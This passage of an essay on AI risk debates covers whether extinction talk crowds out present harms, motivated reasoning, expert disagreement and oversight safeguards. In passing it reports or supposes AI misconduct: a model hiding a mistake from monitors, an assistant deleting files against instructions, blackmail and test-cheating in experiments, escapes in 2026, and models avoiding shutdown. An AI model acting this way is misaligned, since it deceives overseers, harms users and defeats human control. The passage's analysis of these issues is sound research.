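Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, the one result that looks like distraction, is not quite significant (*p* = 0.051), and the larger third study didn't replicate it. That study's estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error that includes zero. The experiments therefore rule out a large effect on these ratings but not a small one.

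In all groups, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. When Hoes announced the results, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her and takes this phrase as a sign that any bias she had was against the finding.

That inference is shaky, because someone who dismisses extinction risk would also welcome the finding that people care more about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more broadly that claims of distraction are sometimes true but usually false.

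The experiments have other limits. Participants gave their ratings just after reading a few headlines, whereas the accusation is about years of coverage. They could also rate every harm as highly as they liked, which a voter choosing between two candidates can't do. Hoes and Gilardi report only how existential headlines affected concern about immediate harms, so their regressions don't test the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic risk.

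In research on climate change, the psychologist Elke Weber helped popularise the idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which people who become more worried about one danger worry less about others. Concern about climate change dropped after the 2008 financial crisis, and Scruggs and Benegal (2012) linked the drop to unemployment. But Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017) used surveys that followed the same Americans over time and found little evidence that economic hardship explained who had changed their minds.

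Covid-19 was a harder test, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found no sign that the pandemic had displaced worry about the climate. Sisco and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately, using surveys in the United States, Italy and China as well as posts on Twitter. People who worried more about Covid tended to worry more about the climate too, but attention to the climate fell as attention to Covid rose.

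Talking about present harms may even draw people to AI safety. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI. They think warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. But a voter who joins a campaign over job losses won't necessarily support rules on biological weapons.

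The evidence mostly suggests that public concern about catastrophic risk and public concern about present harms do not crowd each other out. It is stronger for the claim that talk of extinction does not reduce concern about present harms, because nobody seems to have tested as directly whether talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction.

### News coverage

The Covid research gives more reason to expect crowding out in the news, where space and readers' time are limited. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to find and classify the harms described in 12,385 articles. The articles came from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024.

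In the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic and environmental harms, 31.1% covered malicious use, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered safety failures and limitations. One article could fall into several categories. These categories don't separate catastrophic risks from ordinary problems. "Safety failures" includes both an AI that escapes human control and a chatbot with weak guardrails, and "malicious use" includes both bioweapons and deepfakes. Even so, the shares don't suggest that extinction dominated the news when ChatGPT made AI famous.

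Coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. When writing about safety failures, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable systems.

Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, and many of the rest were behind paywalls. More importantly, they measured the mix of coverage over the whole period, so their results can't show whether coverage of one kind of risk fell when coverage of the other rose. Researchers could test this by counting stories about bias in the weeks before and after a burst of news about extinction, such as the one in May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk. For now, crowding out in the news is plausible in both directions, and present harms appear to have had the larger share of coverage.

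### Legislators' time

A government can work on only one of present harms and catastrophic risk even when the public worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which do not show what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

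American laws don't fit that pattern. By the end of 2025, more than 40 states had passed laws against some kind of deepfake, while only California and New York had passed laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and became federal law in May 2025. Congress passed nothing comparable on catastrophic risk that year.

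These counts are only a rough measure of effort, because a deepfake law can be short and popular, while a frontier safety law may take months of negotiation with the companies it covers. Still, the counts make it hard to argue that fear of extinction has stopped legislators from dealing with present harms.

Loi and colleagues are also concerned about influence behind the scenes. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a major donor to AI safety research, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI, which included nine "Insight Forums" in late 2023. Only one of the nine was mainly about long-term risk and doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The fellowship may have influenced Heinrich, but extinction risk did not dominate the forums.

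California's legislature passed bills on both kinds of harm in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI within 30 days, many of them about present harms such as deepfakes, but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. One of his objections was that SB 1047 concentrated on the largest models and could overlook dangers from smaller, specialised ones. This objection resembles the distraction argument, and it helped to defeat the bill.

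Legislators may also stop early because they believe they have already acted. In experiments on climate policy by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), people who could support a mild measure, making green electricity the default choice, were less likely to support a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and played down the cost of the tax.

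With AI, this could happen in either direction. A minister who has just banned deepfakes may feel they have dealt with AI. A prime minister who hosts a summit on extinction may look active while an unfair algorithm still decides benefit claims. David Thorstad, one of the critics Swoboda and colleagues discuss, accuses political leaders of using existential risk this way. Nobody has repeated the carbon-tax experiment with AI laws, so we don't know how often this happens.

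### Britain renames its institute

The UK AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of an institution dropping a present harm. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

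People who study discrimination had good reason to object, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, did so. The government had said its AI institute would work on bias, then excluded bias while research on catastrophic risks continued.

But the institute also took on new work on present harms, setting up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. The change therefore moved the institute from fairness towards security, not from present harms to future ones. The change came days after JD Vance's speech against "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and a government that wanted good relations with Washington had its own reasons to drop both "safety" and "bias". If those reasons were decisive, concern about extinction didn't cause the loss of work on fairness, although it may have affected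 which work survived.

Judging by the counts, legislators give more time to present harms than to catastrophic risk, which does not appear to crowd out present harms in general. The British case shows that officials can still drop a particular harm from an agency's remit when they revise it.

### Money and staff

Crowding out should be easiest to find in funding, because each dollar can be spent only once. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They think work on long-term risk takes a large share of alignment funding and leaves too little for more immediate problems such as emotional manipulation.

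Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk took money away from work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone to that work. Open Philanthropy also funds global health, farm animal welfare and protection against pandemics. If it had never heard of AI risk, it would probably have given much of the $336 million to these causes, and little of it to research on biased algorithms. The spending may therefore have left less money for people who needed mosquito nets, rather than for work on present harms from AI.

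Other donors have meanwhile increased their spending on AI's effects on society. In October 2025 ten foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, pledged to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as existential risk became more prominent. Funding for both areas seems to have grown, though one might have grown faster without the other.

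Staff are harder to replace than money, at least in the short run. Suppose an agency has 12 engineers who can test AI systems, and a developer gives it three weeks to test a new frontier model. If eight of the engineers leave an audit of the software that screens benefit claims to do this, the audit loses 24 engineer-weeks. The agency can't quickly hire more engineers, because AI companies pay far more than governments do.

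Over several years, a government may be able to hire people who would never otherwise have worked for it. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, previously worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He probably wouldn't have gone to an equality regulator. A lawyer or software engineer without a background in AI safety might have, so agencies compete for some of the same people.

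Crowding out is therefore more plausible for staff than for any of the other resources, especially when an agency has to respond to a sudden release. The evidence for it is still mostly reasoning of this kind. Payroll records and job histories would test it better than any public survey.

### What experts fear and what companies admit

It would be easier to say who was being distracted if experts largely agreed on which harms mattered most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers.

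The experts didn't agree on a small set of priorities. When asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the concentration of power, and 22.1% disinformation. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% would have included any given risk.

They also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no extra precautions. "Catastrophe" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so many of these outcomes would fall far short of extinction. In a separate study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, checked which risks the world's largest listed companies acknowledged in annual reports and other public documents. For the five risks that experts rated most severe, the results were:

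| Risk | Experts' average estimate of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competitive racing | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

More companies mentioned discrimination (41%) than any other risk. Only 2% mentioned misalignment, in which AI acts against human goals or values, and 32% mentioned no AI risk. The number of companies that mentioned a risk had no clear relationship to how severe experts thought it was.

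These figures are some evidence against the accusation that companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing present harms. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the main targets of the accusation, aren't among the listed companies in the study. A company can also easily acknowledge discrimination in an annual report without doing anything about it.

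The figures don't show that attention to discrimination reduces attention to misalignment, either. The only companies that acknowledged misalignment were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. Companies in that sector acknowledged 7.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 for the whole group, so those most willing to discuss unusual risks tended to discuss ordinary ones as well. The gaps are more likely to exist because companies report what could hurt them financially. A bank can lose a discrimination lawsuit, but most of the harm from a race between AI developers would fall on other people.

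The experts' estimates are personal judgements about events with no track record, and each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field. Even so, their answers make it hard to separate present harms from catastrophic ones. They estimated that false information, environmental damage and unemployment each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These are usually among the harms that talk of extinction is supposed to distract from.

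### Work that serves both

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps are partly a caricature. People on both sides want AI developers to be accountable, blame competition for many of the problems, and support many of the same policies. Many researchers fit neither description. Gilardi takes a similar view of his own results and says public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

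The disagreement remains even when people stop using the labels. Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to the chance that AI will escape human control, which one side considers serious and the other negligible. People's values also differ, with some giving priority to those who are worst off now and others counting future generations equally. People who disagree this much will divide a fixed budget differently, even if they discuss it civilly.

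Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk can still share tools. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues point out that one AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard on the model can reduce several risks at once. Incident reports can also serve both kinds of work. If a company's AI assistant deletes a customer's files after she tells it not to, the same report will interest a consumer regulator concerned with her loss and a researcher worried about why the assistant ignored her instruction.

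Audits can share work as well. Suppose that getting access to a model and learning how it works takes ten days, testing it for discrimination takes five, and testing it for dangerous capabilities takes five. Two separate audits would take 30 days, while a joint one would take 20. In this case, adding the tests for catastrophic risk doesn't have to take time away from the work on discrimination.

This works only when both problems involve the same systems. A small program that ranks job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people without being able to help anyone build a weapon, and a law that covers only the largest models won't apply to it. Swoboda and colleagues give another example: removing biased and toxic material from training data could reduce present harms but do little to keep an advanced AI under control.

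Rules on catastrophic risk and rules on present harms can take effect at different times, even within one law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027 or later, as Saeri and colleagues note in their study of companies. Businesses had complained about the cost of complying and the lack of finished technical standards, which are more likely reasons for the delay than fear of extinction. In the meantime, an applicant rejected by a biased hiring program has to rely on older laws against discrimination.

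## How do ideology and self-interest distort the reading of evidence?

A regulator can give a danger her full attention and still misjudge it. The regulator in the earlier example, who had promised the public AI investment, read the whole file, and each of her objections to the hacking test was reasonable. Thorough reading and reasonable objections are fairly typical of motivated reasoning, and they make it hard to spot.

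### Finding reasons for what you want to believe

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures.

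According to Kunda, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The process feels honest to them because they don't notice the facts they never looked for. Such a case is easier to build when the evidence is thin or ambiguous, so motivated reasoning should do the most damage there. The evidence on whether AI will escape human control, for example, leaves room for several reasonable cases.

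Wanting to be accurate helps, within limits. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told this before seeing the evidence.

Some of what looks like wishful thinking may not be. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that a person can reach a flattering conclusion simply because it fits what she already believes. An engineer may expect her company to fix a safety problem because she wants it to, or because she has watched it fix fifty others.

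### A skin cream and a gun ban

The best-known experiment on political bias in reading data is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, reproduce the numbers. In one version, the study was a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

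| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the data count against the cream. Most people conclude that it works because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of people who used it and got better. Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the answer. For two more groups, the table showed whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns.

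59% of participants got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate, roughly the top tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about guns. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did equally well on the skin cream question. On guns, people were more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 among those with high numeracy.

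Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. They accept the easy answer when it suits them, but if it threatens their side, they check the arithmetic and find the mistake, which less numerate people can't do. This selectivity may even be sensible for each individual, since one voter's opinion has almost no effect on gun policy, but she could lose friends over an opinion they reject.

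The claim about numerate people has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment on five political topics with 2,355 people from a representative American panel. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, so the basic bias is real. But better numeracy helped people equally whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the gap appeared only among the less numerate half, though the difference between the halves wasn't statistically significant.

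Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results among earlier replications. The count involves judgement. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) say they reproduced the effect in a study of 746 Western Europeans, but found no greater polarisation among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues class that study as a failure. Yu and Opfer found an effect when they sorted people by their existing opinion of gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity.

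AI researchers' skill with numbers probably doesn't protect them from bias, though it doesn't seem to make them unusually good at fooling themselves. A short puzzle can't show how large the bias becomes when someone's career depends on the answer.

### Money, friends and theories

People can misread evidence about AI because of money or career interests, loyalty to a group, or a theory they already hold. Stagnaro and colleagues separated the effects of the last two. Participants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political identity, even after allowing for their prior beliefs, and about 6 points more likely when it suited those beliefs.

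Suppose a company finds that its new model hid a mistake from its monitors in 4 of 200 test runs. A manager with $3 million in company shares notes that 2% is a low rate and that the test was artificial. A researcher whose friends all work on AI safety calls the behavior early scheming, partly because he would sound naive to them if he called it a bug. A theorist who decided fifteen years ago that advanced AI would deceive its makers takes the four runs as confirmation, though if there had been none, he would have said that the model was hiding its ability.

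The manager might read the result differently if she sold her shares, and the researcher might if he changed his friends, but neither change would alter the theorist's reading. Sticking to a theory despite contrary evidence can be reasonable. In 2011 physicists in Italy seemed to measure particles travelling faster than light. Most of their colleagues assumed that something was wrong with the equipment, and a badly connected cable turned out to be largely responsible. They were right to trust a theory that had survived a century of tests, but no theory about superintelligence has a comparable record.

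### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko is an extreme case of doctrine overriding evidence. Lysenko rejected genetics and believed plants could pass on characteristics they acquired from their environment. According to *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly*, Stalin liked these theories because they were the ideas of "a Soviet Man". Nikolai Vavilov, a leading geneticist who had once mentored Lysenko, died in prison in 1943.

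In August 1948 Lysenko organised a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy with Stalin's approval. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the state intervened in a scientific argument and prohibited research in genetics. On the last day of the meeting, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and several of his opponents recanted. Over the whole campaign, the authorities dismissed or imprisoned more than 3,000 biologists. About 300 scientists signed a protest in 1955, but Lysenko kept much of his influence until 1965.

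The country also lost useful ideas. The geneticist Alexander Serebrovsky had worked out how to control insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, but the authorities ignored him. American scientists later wiped out the screwworm fly in the United States with a related method, releasing sterile males.

Money, loyalty and theory all helped Lysenko rise, but he couldn't have destroyed Soviet genetics without the police. The state was the only employer of Soviet geneticists, and it also controlled the journals and the prisons. An AI researcher who loses an argument in Washington can publish in London or move to Toronto, and many people can test the models independently. Governments also disagree about AI, so no doctrine has the backing that Lysenko's had.

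AI companies have a small part of that power. They hold much of the best evidence and employ many of the people who could interpret it. OpenAI also used to press departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. But a company that hides a result can't make its rivals' scientists deny it. A government that took over frontier AI and developed it in secret would come closer to the Soviet arrangement.

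### The same questions for every camp

Each camp in the AI debate faces its own version of these pressures. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalised communities.

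The three texts disagree about almost everything, but Oldenburg and Papyshev think they all assume that the future is more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. The remedy is a global off switch in the first text, free markets in the second, and research led by affected communities in the third. A reader who accepts any of the three has little reason to consider a modest measure, such as better incident reporting.

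This comparison is useful but somewhat unfair. A manifesto is unlikely to express doubt, and one text can't represent a whole camp. "We will crash unless we brake" is also a conditional prediction, not a fatalistic one. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't show how the stories reach policymakers. They prefer what they call pragmatism, which judges policies by observable results. This isn't neutral either, because it favours people who worry about harms that have already happened.

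Money is the most obvious pressure on company staff and investors. An engineer whose shares would fall if a regulator delayed the next model has a reason to find the safety case convincing. But staff also see results that nobody else sees, and some of the strongest warnings have come from them. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, also appeals to group loyalty in his manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that the manifesto often treats critics as "Luddites" or "communists", which shifts attention from whether a worry is justified to what sort of person has it.

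Safety advocates usually have less money at stake, but many have built their careers and friendships around the danger of AI. Proof that AI was easy to control would be good news for humanity, but it would put them out of work. Critics of AI hype have the opposite incentive. A professor who has spent ten years explaining what language models can't do has a reason to find each new success trivial and to enjoy each failure.

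Governments become committed to AI through their own promises. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. A minister who has announced billions in investment on that basis will not welcome evidence that the technology is dangerous or disappointing.

### What would count against doom, or against optimism?

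A theory that can explain any result suits a motivated reasoner. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of having such a theory. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.) Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that today's training methods give AI strange goals that nobody can predict, and that a superintelligent AI would kill us in pursuing them.

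Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. They don't ask for proof from a superintelligence, since none exists yet. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to seem friendly, so its behavior is weak evidence of its real goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but silly to believe without specific evidence.

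Friendly behaviour by today's chatbots is some evidence against the pessimistic theory. Suppose you give that theory a 50% chance of being true, and it implies an 80% chance that today's chatbots would be friendly, while the optimistic theory implies 95%. Seeing friendly chatbots should then lower your confidence in the pessimistic theory to about 46%. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the evidence is weak, but they would be wrong to ignore it. Their theory is unfalsifiable only if they decide what it predicts after seeing the result.

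Barnett and colleagues also make a good argument that evolution could shape people only through their genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They therefore expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. But this argument is theoretical too, and they support it with an analogy to how children absorb their culture's values. A commenter on their post defended the other side's use of theory, saying that a lack of data doesn't refute an argument that a future technology logically implies a risk.

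Optimists also have trouble with the same test. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI blackmailing people in experiments, cheating on coding tasks and praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the cases support the view that AI has human-like drives. But almost anything a model trained on human writing does will resemble something people do, so if blackmail doesn't count as evidence of alien drives, it is hard to think of an observation that would.

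Andreessen's manifesto is an even clearer case. He believes there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", so whenever technology fails to solve a problem, he can say that we need more of it.

A better version of optimism makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Barnett and colleagues think AI will pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can sometimes resist control but is too weak to take over the world, and that developers will find and fix problems along the way. They wrote this in November 2025, and the escapes of 2026 look like one of these stages. Optimists can point out that nobody died and that OpenAI closed the holes, while pessimists can point out that another model reached an outside chatbot two months after the first break-in. Both sides could say now what they expect next. If serious escapes keep getting more frequent despite the fixes,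 that should count against the view that developers can fix problems as they arise. If much stronger models go several years without a serious escape, under tests their developers can't tune them to pass, that should count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

Barnett and colleagues aren't neutral. They run Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate work, and they say that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't neutral either, because they have a book to sell and an institute to fund.

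### Why experts disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue things like resources and self-preservation. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

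Field's survey shows that concern about AI and familiarity with its jargon go together, but it can't show why. A safety advocate will probably conclude that the sceptics haven't done the reading. A sceptic can answer that only people who already fear AI bother to learn the jargon, just as people who know many astrological terms tend to believe in astrology.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to rule out ignorance as an explanation for disagreement about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records on other questions. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability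 of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The researchers then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But even a top crux was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The researchers found some evidence that participants had understood each other. Most of the disagreement seemed to come from longer-term expectations and general views about how quickly the world changes and how well people cope.

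The two groups were much closer on a different question, which was how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

This suggests that prior theories matter more to the dispute than either side's ignorance. It doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since people may have chosen those theories partly because they liked them, and 22 participants are too few to establish how common each explanation is. Still, a person can study the other side's arguments in good faith for weeks and give an estimate that differs from theirs by a factor of more than 100.

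### When is asking for proof a way to delay?

When experts disagree this much, waiting for better evidence seems sensible. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers called in 2024 for AI policy based on science and evidence, partly because a rule against a danger that doesn't exist can still do harm. The Future Society's 2023 proposal, which set its computing threshold far too low, shows that they had reason to worry.

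In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against requiring too much evidence before acting on AI risks. The evidence on AI is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are easier to measure than others. Unprecedented dangers also have no track record. If officials act only on proof, they will systematically neglect harms that are hidden, slow or new.

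Casper and his co-authors also point to industries that have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, with tobacco as a leading example. In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. The cigarette companies said in hundreds of newspapers in January 1954 that there was "no proof" that smoking caused the disease, and promised to fund research. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006, an American federal judge found that the companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking.

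The comparison between tobacco and AI has limits. Smokers were already dying when tobacco companies asked for more research, so the companies were disputing evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable data on AI takeover. Many people who ask for evidence on AI also have no financial interest in the answer, and some AI companies are warning about the danger themselves.

We can often tell whether someone who wants more evidence before regulating AI is being prudent or stalling by asking what evidence would be enough and whether they want anyone to collect it. Suppose a licensing system for AI would cost $2 billion a year and would prevent $30 billion a year in damage if a certain danger is real, which has a 5% chance. The expected damage is $1.5 billion a year, less than the licences would cost, so the government should hold off. But suppose companies could be made to report their test results,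 at a cost of $50 million a year, and the reports would show whether the danger is real. The government would then need licences only in the 5% case, at an average cost of $0.1 billion a year. The reports would save about $1.4 billion a year, 28 times what they cost. Someone who opposes the licences on these numbers may be prudent, but someone who also opposes the reports is blocking the evidence they ask for.

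Casper and his co-authors similarly think that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals that would help.

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said regulation needed an empirical basis and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders. Their 2025 report used tobacco as a cautionary example and recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In September 2025, Newsom signed a law with versions of all three. His demand for evidence delayed regulation by a year, but it also led to a law that will produce evidence.

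### Parties and campaign money

AI risk could become much harder to discuss if it turned into a party issue. Kahan and colleagues stress that factual questions rarely become party issues. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example, and on questions like that, people who understand science better usually hold more accurate views.

So far, AI worries both parties. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. They differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats saying they did. That gap may reflect who was president more than views about AI. In September 2026 a resignation from Anthropic alarmed both the Republican Ted Cruz and the socialist Bernie Sanders, while President Trump was dismissing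 calls to slow down. If Republican voters come to see concern about AI as disloyalty to him, the parties could still divide over it.

The industry's political money has gone to both parties. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. It supports light national rules instead of differing state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups set up separate funds for Republicans and Democrats, which may help keep AI from becoming a partisan issue.

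Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a Democrat who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Advertisements against him attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company, because of its work for immigration enforcement, a subject more likely to upset Democratic voters than AI safety. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores has a new reason to find the case for regulation weak, even if the spending doesn't immediately change how he reads the evidence on AI. After arguing in a few speeches that the case is weak, he may sincerely believe it.

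### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

Every camp has motives, so people can answer almost any claim about AI by pointing to the motives of whoever made it. This is a mistake when the claim comes with an argument that others can check. For example, whether Barnett and colleagues are right about evolution and training depends on how training works, not on their start-up's business plan.

Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An independent evaluator would call it safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't, so her approval should raise your confidence that it is safe to 75%. An employee of the developer would call it safe 95% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't, so his approval should raise your confidence only to 54%. His motive makes his approval very weak evidence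 of safety, but his approval still isn't evidence of danger.

If the same employee says that the model is unsafe, the chance that he is right is 80%, because he would rarely say so about a safe model. A warning from inside a company can therefore be good evidence. But this assumes that the warning goes against the employee's interests, which critics who think that fear sells AI would dispute.

A motive is also a reason to look for what someone has left out. A company can publish ten accurate test results and withhold an eleventh. Checking the ten won't reveal the omission, so reviewers need to ask for any unpublished results.

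## Which safeguards hold up against these pressures?

Reviewers who work inside an AI company can ask for the test result that it left out of its report. But they can't make the company wait, and they have no power over its rivals. Most safeguards are similarly partial:

| Safeguard | Failures it mainly counters | Who can enforce it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Motivated reasoning | The parties to the contract | Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI |
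| Audits and reporting required by law | Motivated reasoning, racing | Regulators and attorneys general | EU powers began in August; New York's law starts in January |
| White House Accord | Motivated reasoning | Nobody | Six companies signed in September |
| Liability and insurance | Racing, deliberate acceleration | Courts and insurers | California is suing OpenAI; compulsory insurance is a proposal |
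| Agreements to slow down | Racing | The parties, or a government that backs them | Proposals |
| US–China dialogue | Racing between states | Nobody | The two leaders discussed AI in November |
| Scored forecasts | Alarmism, motivated reasoning | Nobody | Research groups publish some |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Racing, motivated reasoning | Depends on who wrote them | Mostly in companies' own frameworks |

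None of these safeguards is aimed at distraction. Auditors examine what their terms of reference cover, so officials can best counter distraction by including both present harms and catastrophic risk in those terms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic moved first. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

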